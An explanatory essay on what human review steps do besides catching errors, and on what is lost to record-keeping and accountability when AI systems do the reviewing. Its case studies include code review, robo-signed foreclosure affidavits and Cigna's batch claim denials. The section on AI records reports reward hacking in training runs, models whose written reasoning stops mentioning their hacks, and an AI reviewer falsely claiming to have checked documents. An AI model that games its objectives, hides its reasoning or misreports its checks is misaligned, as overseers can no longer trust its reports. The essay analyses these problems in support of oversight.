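# What human review steps do besides catching errors, and what is lost when AI takes them over

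## What does a human review step do besides catch errors?

Many organisations use review steps, in which a person examines a proposed action and approves or refuses it before it takes effect. For example, a programmer's edit goes to a colleague before it enters the product, a loan application goes to an officer who can refuse it, and a screening mammogram goes to a second radiologist. The stated purpose is usually to catch errors. AI systems now do a growing share of the examining, and in some processes all of it. Judging that change requires considering both how well they catch errors and what else human review accomplished.

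The sociologist Robert Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949) distinguishes the manifest functions of a practice, which participants intend and recognise, from its latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony, whose manifest function is to bring rain. Its latent function is to gather scattered members of the group for a common activity, and an observer who judged the ceremony only by rainfall could not explain why it persists.

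An incidental function of a review step is a slightly looser notion. It is something useful that the step does, but that is not its stated purpose and that nobody designed it to do. People may well have noticed it, but the step wasn't set up for it, so it is easy to leave out when someone specifies a replacement.

### One code change, from upload to approval

Software is a good place to observe these functions because its tools log nearly everything. Suppose a programmer at a payments company edits the routine that rounds converted currency amounts. The proposed edit is called a code change (most companies call it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff), and it becomes part of the shared program only when someone merges it. The programmer and the routine are invented, but the steps follow Google's published account of its own process.

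The programmer uploads the change with a description, looks it over and mails it to a reviewer. The change has no effect until the reviewer gets to it, so the reviewer's time sets the pacing, limiting how many changes take effect and how fast. Google acknowledges that mandatory review slows its engineers down and that they complain about this. Programmers who would otherwise put off writing tests also tend to write them before sending the change, because they know someone will read it.

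Code review can also teach both people something and leave a record of it. Suppose a reviewer asks why a routine rounds half a cent to the nearest even digit, and the author replies that the accountants require it. The reviewer learns a business rule, and the author learns that the reason isn't clear from the code. The exchange stays attached to the change, where an engineer can find it five years later before changing the rounding by mistake.

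Code review also passes on standards, as when the reviewer objects to a variable name. Google designed its process to do this. Each change needs three approvals: a peer must find it correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the program must want it there, and someone certified in the programming language must confirm that it follows the company's conventions. One person often gives all three.

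Code reviewers were giving feedback on automatic checkers well before anyone used a language model as a reviewer. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google's checkers posted comments on code under review. Reviewers could click "Please fix" on a comment, and both reviewers and code authors could click "Not useful". Google repaired or switched off the checkers that drew too many "Not useful" clicks.

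Finally, the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me" and the author merges it. Both their names are now on the change, which makes both of them accountable for it. If the rounding goes wrong and a colleague has to revert the change (undo it after the merge), everyone knows whom to ask, and the reviewer can't easily claim not to have known about it.

The reviewer in this story found no bug.

Lending and medicine have the same six functions, as these everyday examples illustrate:

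| Function | Software | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The comment thread stays attached to the code change | The loan file holds the officer's reasons | The radiologist's report goes into the patient's notes |
| Accountability | The reviewer's name stands beside the author's | The officer who signed answers to the auditors | The doctor who signed answers for the reading |
| Pacing | A change waits until a colleague has time | A large payment waits for a second signature | A scan waits for its second reader |
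| People's learning | A newcomer learns the program from reviewers' questions | A junior analyst learns what worries the credit committee | A trainee studies a consultant's corrections to a draft report |
| Feedback for machines | "Not useful" clicks show which checkers need repair | Approvals and later repayments become data for credit-scoring models | Radiologists' readings become labels for image-reading software |
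| Standards | Reviewers hold authors to shared conventions | Officers converge on what counts as proof of income | Readers converge on which findings justify recalling a patient |

### How much of review is catching errors?

Code review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan published a procedure of planned meetings, assigned roles and written checklists. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Fagan reported that these inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. Companies later replaced the meetings with quick comments in a shared tool, but they still expected review to find bugs.

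Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared that expectation with what reviews at Microsoft contained. They watched 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams review code, interviewed them, and then surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers about their reasons for reviewing. They also drew 200 discussion threads at random from the company's review tool and sorted the 570 comments by hand, developing the categories as they went. The comments came from existing logs, so nobody had written them for a researcher.

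Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of the managers and for 44% of the programmers. Among programmers, 39% put improving the code first, by which they meant making it more readable or consistent, or removing dead parts. Far fewer gave first place to team awareness (9%), knowledge transfer (8%) or shared ownership of the code (6%). (These add up to more than 100%, presumably because some respondents gave joint first places.)

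But only 78 of the 570 comments, or 14%, were about defects, the fourth most common of nine categories. The most common category, at 29%, was improvements to code that already worked, followed by questions and answers about what a change meant. Of the defect comments, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and only 5 were about security. An online textbook chapter, also called *Modern Code Review*, puts the share of comments about functional defects at 14% to 25% across several studies, so the Microsoft figure is at the low end of that range.

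Bacchelli and Bird explain the gap by saying that reviewers often didn't understand the change well enough to find its deeper faults. Of the programmers they surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and interviewees admitted that reviewers fall back on formatting because it is easy. One senior developer had seen reviewers correct the layout of code and miss a security problem in it. On this account, part of the gap exists because reviewers failed to find errors they were supposed to catch, so the gap doesn't prove that review was never really about errors.

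Counting comments is also a poor way to measure the value of review. One comment that stops a security hole may be worth more than a hundred about names. The count leaves out conversations at people's desks, which reviewers used in 20% to 40% of cases to find out what a change was about. It also barely captures learning. Only 12 comments pointed an author to something to read, although all but one of the interviewees brought up learning without being asked. Bacchelli and Bird acknowledge that they have no hard evidence for such benefits, only what people told them.

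The Google study also suggests that review does more than find bugs. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed 12 employees, surveyed engineers about a change each had recently sent for review, and analysed logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. One of the company's first employees told them that Google had introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. All 44 engineers who answered the survey agreed that code review at Google was valuable, though only 2 said that the comments on their change had found a bug.

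Google was merging about 20,000 changes each working day, so if the rate of two in 44 held across the company, reviews would catch about 900 bugs a day. That estimate is rough because the rate comes from only 44 answers. Still, catching errors can justify code review even if most reviews don't catch any.

Most changes in the logs drew no comment except the approval, and the typical change had one reviewer. Half of all changes finished review in under four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier measurements at AMD, Microsoft and the Chrome OS project. For most changes, the only visible result of review was a record of who approved the change and when.

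Sadowski and colleagues also looked for evidence of learning. Engineers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and engineers had seen many more files than they had edited. Both patterns fit the idea that review teaches people the codebase, but the decline in comments has other possible explanations, such as reviewers deferring to senior people.

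Emma Söderberg, who co-authored the study, later summarised the history of the practice on a slide in her lecture *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020). The slide gave the goal as knowledge sharing and listed enforcement of style and design, proper tests, and security and oversight as "discovered benefits". A bank would have made oversight the goal and knowledge sharing a discovered benefit. So whether a function is incidental depends on what the organisation set out to do, and a function is no longer latent in Merton's sense once someone has listed it as a benefit.

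Both studies describe people reviewing other people's code, before AI agents wrote changes or commented on them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines more recent activity in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among merged changes written by AI agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, which is about the rate for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as a reviewer, agents' code gets independent review more often than human-written code does, but if they count as an author checking their own work, it gets it less often. Practitioners disagree about whether agents could take over reviewing altogether.

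### What lawmakers want a person for

Lawyers have approached the same subject by asking why the law puts people into automated decisions. More than forty government policies in the United States require some human oversight of algorithms. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers rarely say what the person is supposed to do, and they list nine possible roles. Some of these match the six functions closely, some match only loosely, and several match none of them.

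| Role | What the person is there to do | Nearest function of a review step |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | The stated purpose, catching errors |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | None, though it relies on skills that people have kept |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Record |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those whom the decision affects | None |
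| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Accountability |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that something was done, or represent human values | Record and, loosely, standards |
| Friction | Slow automated decisions down | Pacing |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | None |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | None |

Crootof and colleagues' list has no separate row for people's learning or feedback for machines. They call the list illustrative, so this isn't an oversight, but the omission probably follows from their definition of a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision. Learning and feedback do little for that decision but help with later ones, because the person gets better at making them or a machine uses the earlier answers to make them. A legislator worried about one applicant's benefits therefore has no reason to consider either.

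When things go wrong, lawmakers turn to human review to correct errors, and Michigan shows both why they do and how little it can guarantee. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, charge people with it and begin seizing their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the reviewers' effect. Still, an error rate of almost half is very poor for a step meant to catch errors. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

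### The substitution myth

One way to divide review work between people and machines is to list the tasks and assign each to whichever does it better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces this approach to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who proposed in 1951 to identify the essential functions of a job and then assign each to a human operator or a machine. Engineers came to call the results MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

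Such lists assume that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, an assumption researchers call the substitution myth. The educational website Robotics Through Science Fiction credits the term to the cognitive scientists David Woods and Eric Hollnagel, while other writers credit Woods and Sidney Dekker. The website likens the mistake to budgeting for a car but forgetting about insurance and fuel. Dekker and Woods, quoted by Crootof and colleagues, argue that automation, as well as removing a human weakness, "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often ones that nobody anticipated. For example, a person who used to do the task now has to watch a machine do it, and people are bad at sustained watching. *Impacts of machine learning on work* similarly distinguishes automating a task from automating work, since other tasks may depend on the one that the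 machine has taken.

Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that code reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The help seems to have drawn their attention towards easy problems instead of freeing it for hard ones. Bacchelli and Bird had earlier recommended automating comments on style and simple slips, reasonably expecting that this would free reviewers to look for subtler defects.

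The myth is most misleading about incidental functions, because nobody can allocate a function that isn't on the task list. When a machine takes over a review step, each of the step's functions may be kept, supplied in another way, or lost. Even modest automation can do all three at once. Suppose a team stops checking code layout by hand and installs a program that rejects badly formatted changes. The team keeps its record, because the review tool logs the program's objections just as it logged the reviewer's. The program now enforces the layout standard, probably more consistently than the reviewer did. But newcomers who used to hear from a colleague why the convention exists now see only an error message, and they lose that explanation unless somebody writes it down.

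Losing a function isn't always bad. The team may be right that nobody needs reviewers to explain indentation, and a delay or a signature may have done less good than its defenders suppose. But people can only choose to keep or replace a function if they know it exists, and otherwise it can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

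## What record does a human approval leave, and what does an automated one leave?

An approval can leave three kinds of record, and an automated reviewer isn't equally good at all of them. This is true even though leaving a record looks like the easiest of the six functions to preserve under automation, since software logs much of what it does anyway.

A log records what happened and when. A statement of reasons explains why the reviewer approved or refused. An attestation is a person's signed statement that they checked something. The code change at the payments company left all three. The review tool logged the time of the approval, the comment thread held the reason for the rounding rule, and "looks good to me" was a weak attestation that a second person had read the code.

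People use these records for different purposes. If the rounding goes wrong, engineers reconstruct the incident from the log, which shows which version was running and what else changed that hour. Someone contesting a decision needs the reasons for it, because a timestamp alone gives them nothing to dispute. US law therefore makes lenders give rejected applicants the main reasons, at least on request. Auditors rely heavily on attestations because they can't repeat every check. They test a sample and otherwise trust the signatures, assuming that people don't sign for work they haven't done.

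### Robo-signing

That assumption failed on a huge scale in the US mortgage industry. Mortgage servicers collect payments for a loan's owner and start foreclosure if the borrower stops paying. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Maine law set foreclosure crisis in motion* (2010), 23 states handled foreclosures through their courts. An employee of the servicer signed an affidavit, a written statement sworn before a notary, that they knew the loan's records and that the borrower owed a certain sum. A judge could then decide the case on paper unless the facts were in dispute, so few cases needed a trial.

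At GMAC Mortgage, one of the largest servicers, that employee was often Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14. He described his work under oath in Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). Outside lawyers uploaded affidavits with the figures already filled in, and his staff printed them, stamped his name on them and brought them to his cubicle in folders. About 400 documents arrived each day. He was signing 6,000 to 8,000 a month and agreed he might have signed 10,000 the previous December.

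Stephan compared the borrower's name and the main sums with the company's computer system, then signed. He didn't read the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached. His staff took the signed papers to a notary, and he never appeared before the notary. He insisted that he checked the figures on every affidavit and that each took him five to ten minutes. At 400 documents a day, even five minutes each would have taken 33 hours, though some weren't affidavits and may have been quicker.

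The practice came to light through one foreclosure in Maine. In 2009 Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, moved to foreclose on Nicolle Bradbury, who had lost her job and couldn't afford her payments of $474 a month. According to ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*, a volunteer lawyer named Thomas Cox picked her file more or less at random at a legal aid office. Cox had once handled foreclosures for lenders. The Press Herald reported that he grew suspicious after seeing Stephan's signature on many documents. In June 2010 he travelled to Pennsylvania to question Stephan. Few borrowers could have done the same. Cox's group estimated that only one in ten homeowners had a lawyer.

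Stephan had sworn in the affidavit that the loan records were in his custody and control. In his deposition, he said he could look them up on a computer system, which he didn't control. He didn't remember signing Bradbury's affidavit. Fannie Mae asked the court to keep the deposition from the public, but the court refused. It found that the affidavit was in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae to pay $23,779.36 of Bradbury's legal costs.

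Maine's highest court upheld that penalty in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011) and called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". A dissenting judge wanted the lower court to consider going further, noting that the affidavit omitted an agreement changing the terms of the loan and that a Florida court had sanctioned GMAC for the same practices in 2006.

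ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal* collects testimony from several companies, not just GMAC. An employee of OneWest Bank spent no more than 30 seconds on each document. A Chase employee had no personal knowledge of what she was signing, but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

The US housing department's (HUD) Office of Inspector General investigated the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages. Its *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes employees who signed as many as 600 documents a day and notaries who stamped as many as 1,000. The bank gave some signers the title "vice president of loan documentation" solely so that they could sign.

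A manager at Wells Fargo planned a two-week trial in which she and her staff would read and verify each affidavit before signing it, to show how many people the work needed. A verified affidavit looked just like an unverified one, but verifying took longer, and a backlog built up within days. Senior managers noticed the delay and told her to go back to signing without reading.

It is less clear how many borrowers lost homes they should have kept. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had documents showing they could foreclose. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the servicer had already approved the borrower for a trial of easier terms. At some servicers, the sums in the affidavits didn't match the internal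 records. The differences were typically under $500, and nearly half were to the borrower's disadvantage.

According to the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the regulators found pervasive problems with documents but no widespread wrongful foreclosures. The regulators warned that they couldn't reliably estimate the number of wrongful foreclosures from their sample, and they hadn't analysed each loan's full payment history. Still, most of the debts seem to have been real, even though the signers hadn't done the checking they swore to.

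In February 2012 the five servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states. According to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012), they committed $20 billion to relief for borrowers, such as reducing what people owed, and $5 billion in cash to state and federal governments, of which $1.5 billion would go to people who had lost their homes. The deal also covered other abuses, including deceptive offers of loan modifications, so the $25 billion wasn't a penalty for robo-signing alone.

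The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) reports that five mortgage servicers used flawed processes for 34,357 insurance claims worth $4.1 billion. The resulting court judgments required signers to review reliable evidence of a default before swearing to it, and required servicers to train those signers.

Even the empty signatures gave Cox the name of someone to question under oath. A lawyer quoted by Pew Charitable Trusts thought matters were much worse in states where foreclosures bypassed the courts, because no judge looked at the papers.

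### Does an AI reviewer leave a better record?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that automated review leaves a better record, as part of a wider case against mandatory human review. Coding agents, AI systems that can write code, read files and run tests, produce structured reports that people can search and analyse. People can also run the review again at any time. Monperrus writes that human comment threads age poorly by comparison.

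This argument is strong for logs. Stephan kept no log of what he signed, and the regulators found that most servicers had no clear trail linking the figures in an affidavit to their own systems. A program that compared each affidavit with the loan account could have saved the figures and the result for all 400 documents a day. An investigator could then have searched for every affidavit with a missing exhibit.

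An auditor can also use such a log to catch a false report of checking, such as when an AI reviewer reports that it read four exhibits but the log shows that it opened only one. The same test works on people when their tools log what they open.

An AI review is harder to repeat than Monperrus suggests in *The End of Code Review*, which calls agents' reviews deterministic. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same review can produce different verdicts. To repeat a review closely, a company has to keep the exact model, instructions and files, and AI companies retire old models. A company can still learn something by running the same review twenty times and counting the approvals, whereas a person asked again would remember their first answer.

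Recording the reasons for an automated approval is a bigger problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company could file that text as the reasons for the approval, but the text may leave out what drove the decision.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that widened the gap. Google was training a model with a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns memorised answers. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

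During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

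This was a small run and not part of any production model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. But similar accidents have affected a major model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood doesn't show that the model became less open as a result, only that there is less reason to trust what it writes. Even a complete log of such reasoning wouldn't, on its own, show a reader what the model had left out.

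People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, so a model's reasoning may sometimes be the better of two imperfect accounts. But a human reviewer may know things that nobody wrote down, and colleagues can ask about them later. At Microsoft, for example, conversations at people's desks left no trace in the review tool.

The foreclosure regulators had the same problem. They warned that their files might omit conversations in which a servicer's employee had told a borrower to fall behind on the loan in order to qualify for easier terms. An AI reviewer reading those files would also have missed those conversations, but an investigator could ask the employee about them. This doesn't always work. Stephan couldn't remember the affidavit that made him famous. A company can also question an AI reviewer a year later, but without new information, the model can only reinterpret what is already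 in the log.

Attestation is the record that automation is least able to supply. A model can output "I have checked the exhibits", but no person has given their word. Monperrus proposes giving agents cryptographically signed identities, which would help to prove which system approved a change but not that it had checked anything. Monperrus would keep human approval where the law requires a named person to be accountable. An organisation could ask an employee to sign for the AI's reviews, but if hundreds arrive each day, that employee will have much the same job as Stephan.

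### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

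These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

Article 12 doesn't generally require a statement of reasons or a signature. For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces from cameras, it does require the log to identify the people who verified the match. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them.

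Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, puts more weight on the reviewer. It requires securities firms to have a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) review their transactions and to keep written evidence of the review. Firms must also review employees' business correspondence and record the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under the rule's supplementary material, merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it.

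## Who answers for a decision that no person approved?

People use "accountability" for two effects of having a person approve a decision. If something goes wrong, the approval settles who must explain the decision and repair the damage. It may also make people more careful beforehand, because they expect somebody to ask about their work.

An organisation can keep one of these effects and lose the other. Suppose the payments company lets an AI reviewer approve code changes and records a programmer as the named owner of each one. The owner is responsible for the change whether or not they examined it. If the rounding goes wrong, everyone still knows whom to ask. But naming an owner makes the code safer only if the prospect of being asked leads the owner to look at the code beforehand.

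### Does expecting to answer make people careful?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking themselves. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid's advice against better evidence.

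The participants were students doing a simulated flying task. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on related studies, describes such a task. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. An automated aid alerted them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

In one study in that report, 80 students each responded to 100 events, and half of the students had the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave wrong advice, which students followed 3.92 times on average. Using the aid was still sensible, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

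The accountability experiment varied what students expected to have to justify. Some expected to justify their overall performance, some the accuracy of their decisions, and some only something narrower, such as their speed. A control group didn't have to justify anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. So accountability can reduce automation bias, but the effect depends on what people are accountable for.

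Shah and Bliss (2017) found something similar in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

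Professionals were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a flight simulation with pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that telling them they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel that way. The instruction may have added little because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. Reviewers at work probably resemble the pilots more than the students.

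There is much more research on accountability without automation. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews it and concludes that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, asks how people reached their judgement and has a legitimate reason for asking.

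These conditions make sense. Someone who knows the boss's view can adopt it without much further thought, and someone who has already committed to a decision will tend to defend it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." Tetlock and Mellers write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability sometimes leads people to take contrary evidence more seriously, but it can also make them avoid risks or stick with a failing course because they have already spent money on it.

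Tetlock and Mellers also compare judging people by their results with judging them by how they worked. People can easily manipulate results. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company. Judging the process avoids blaming people for bad luck, but the process can turn into a ritual that people perform to avoid questions.

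Code review meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Programmers know before they write the code that an informed colleague will read it and may ask for reasons. But they often know the colleague's tastes too, and may write to suit them instead of thinking harder. Robo-signing met almost none of the conditions. Jeffrey Stephan could sign thousands of affidavits a month with little reason to expect questions about any of them.

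### Can an engineer be accountable to a machine?

*Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) examines what happens to engineers' sense of accountability when an AI system reviews their code. The researchers first interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The four main reasons were personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their work and reputation.

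Because people may flatter themselves in interviews, the researchers then watched engineers review code in four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent an hour on a peer review, then an hour on a review by a large language model. In the first hour, colleagues discussed the code and came to share responsibility for its quality with its author. The language model disrupted this process because the engineers doubted that its comments were reliable and, as the researchers put it, "one cannot be accountable to an LLM".

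Better models may well overcome the doubts about reliability, but even an excellent AI reviewer would not be a colleague whose respect the author could lose. However, a two-hour staged session can't show how a real team adapts. Engineers whose code an AI reviews may still feel accountable to the colleagues who must maintain it.

*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) examined how engineers feel when their code is criticized. Twenty engineers submitted code and received comments from two or three peers and from ChatGPT. Criticism from peers could hurt, and engineers coped by reinterpreting it, talking it over, avoiding it or becoming defensive. ChatGPT's comments were consistently polite and took less emotional effort to handle, although the early ones were long and tiring to work through.

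If reputation is one of the things that make engineers careful, some of the discomfort of review may be useful, even though most people would welcome less of it. The other three reasons for being careful depend less on an audience, so engineers who care about their craft may stay careful when only a machine reads their code. Neither study measured whether the code got better or worse.

### Whom do practitioners hold responsible?

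Developers mostly expect that a person will still have to answer for decisions about code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank about the next five years of code review. 47% expected to spend more time reviewing and 23% expected less. The questions didn't mention AI, but many respondents brought it up. Several wanted people to keep reviewing AI-written code so that somebody remained responsible, and one hoped this would help the company avoid lawsuits. Another predicted that developers would have to review both the code and the AI's review of it.

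A developer who accepts an AI's verdict has more to answer for than before, since a colleague may later ask why they accepted it. Dorner and colleagues suggest that automation may redistribute accountability instead of removing it. But they collected people's expectations and didn't count how many people held each view.

Swedish breast radiologists were less sure who would answer. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) reports a late 2021 survey of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, to which 47 of the 105 members replied. Swedish screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently read the same mammogram. The most popular option, preferred by 21 respondents, was for AI to replace one of the two readers. Only two preferred AI that reads alone.

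The survey let respondents hold several parties responsible at once. This table gives the number who held each one responsible to a high or somewhat high degree:

| Held responsible | When AI assists radiologists | When AI reads alone |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 31 of 47 (66%) | 6 of 47 (13%) |
| The AI system | 18 of 47 (38%) | 23 of 47 (49%) |

More respondents also held healthcare providers and developers responsible when AI read alone. It seems fair that radiologists shouldn't answer for mammograms they never saw. But nearly half of respondents put responsibility on the AI system itself, which can't compensate a patient, lose a licence or appear in court. One respondent called responsibility the most difficult part and thought the healthcare system should probably take it on, even though the AI system and its developer ought to be accountable. These are the opinions of a small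 group and don't determine who would be legally liable.

When a decision harms a customer, a court may simply hold the organisation responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. Such rulings also give companies a reason to test their systems in advance, even if no employee feels personally responsible for each answer.

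### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how little this review could involve at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers.

A system called PXDX compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. It sent claims that didn't match to medical directors, doctors whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

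Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 of them. Cigna sent the doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. The doctors therefore had to answer for their speed, which gave them little reason to check whether a denial was right.

Nicholas van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of the denials. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

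Van Terheyden could see from the signature on the first letter which doctor was formally responsible, but that didn't get his case reviewed or the decision corrected. He got it reversed because he could take it to someone outside Cigna. Few patients go that far. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anybody care. A former executive, Ron Howrigon, disputed the stated purpose, saying Cigna had been paying these claims before. An internal presentation from 2014 supports him on at least one test, for nerve damage. Cigna was then paying every claim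 for that test, and its officials estimated that adding it to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million.

Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each by hand would require many more doctors. A list of accepted tests could well be right most of the time, but if only one patient in twenty appeals, the insurer will rarely learn when the list is wrong.

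Two Cigna members in California later sued the company. According to The Hospitalist, they allege it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding.

### The case against making a person answer

Requiring a person's signature can also be unfair to that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. These operators take the blame when a system fails, even though they had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

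One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude, stalled the plane. Elish argues that public accounts dwelt on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little weight to the automation that had left them unpractised and then suddenly handed them control.

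A reviewer who signs for an AI system can end up in much the same position. One of the Swedish radiologists worried about dismissing an AI finding that later turned out to be cancer. This respondent wrote that AI flags so many things that radiologists would face that risk "all the time". Following up every flag would send healthy women for needless tests, but radiologists who dismiss a flag may be blamed if it turns out to be cancer.

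Elish argues against holding people responsible for what they can't control, which still leaves a case for holding some people responsible. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they have enough time and information to judge it and the authority to refuse it. The Wells Fargo manager who tried to have her staff verify their affidavits understood the problem and was willing to fix it, but her superiors could order her to stop.

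Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and override them when they shouldn't. The policies may do harm by making faulty systems look safe. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and it can blame that official when something goes wrong.

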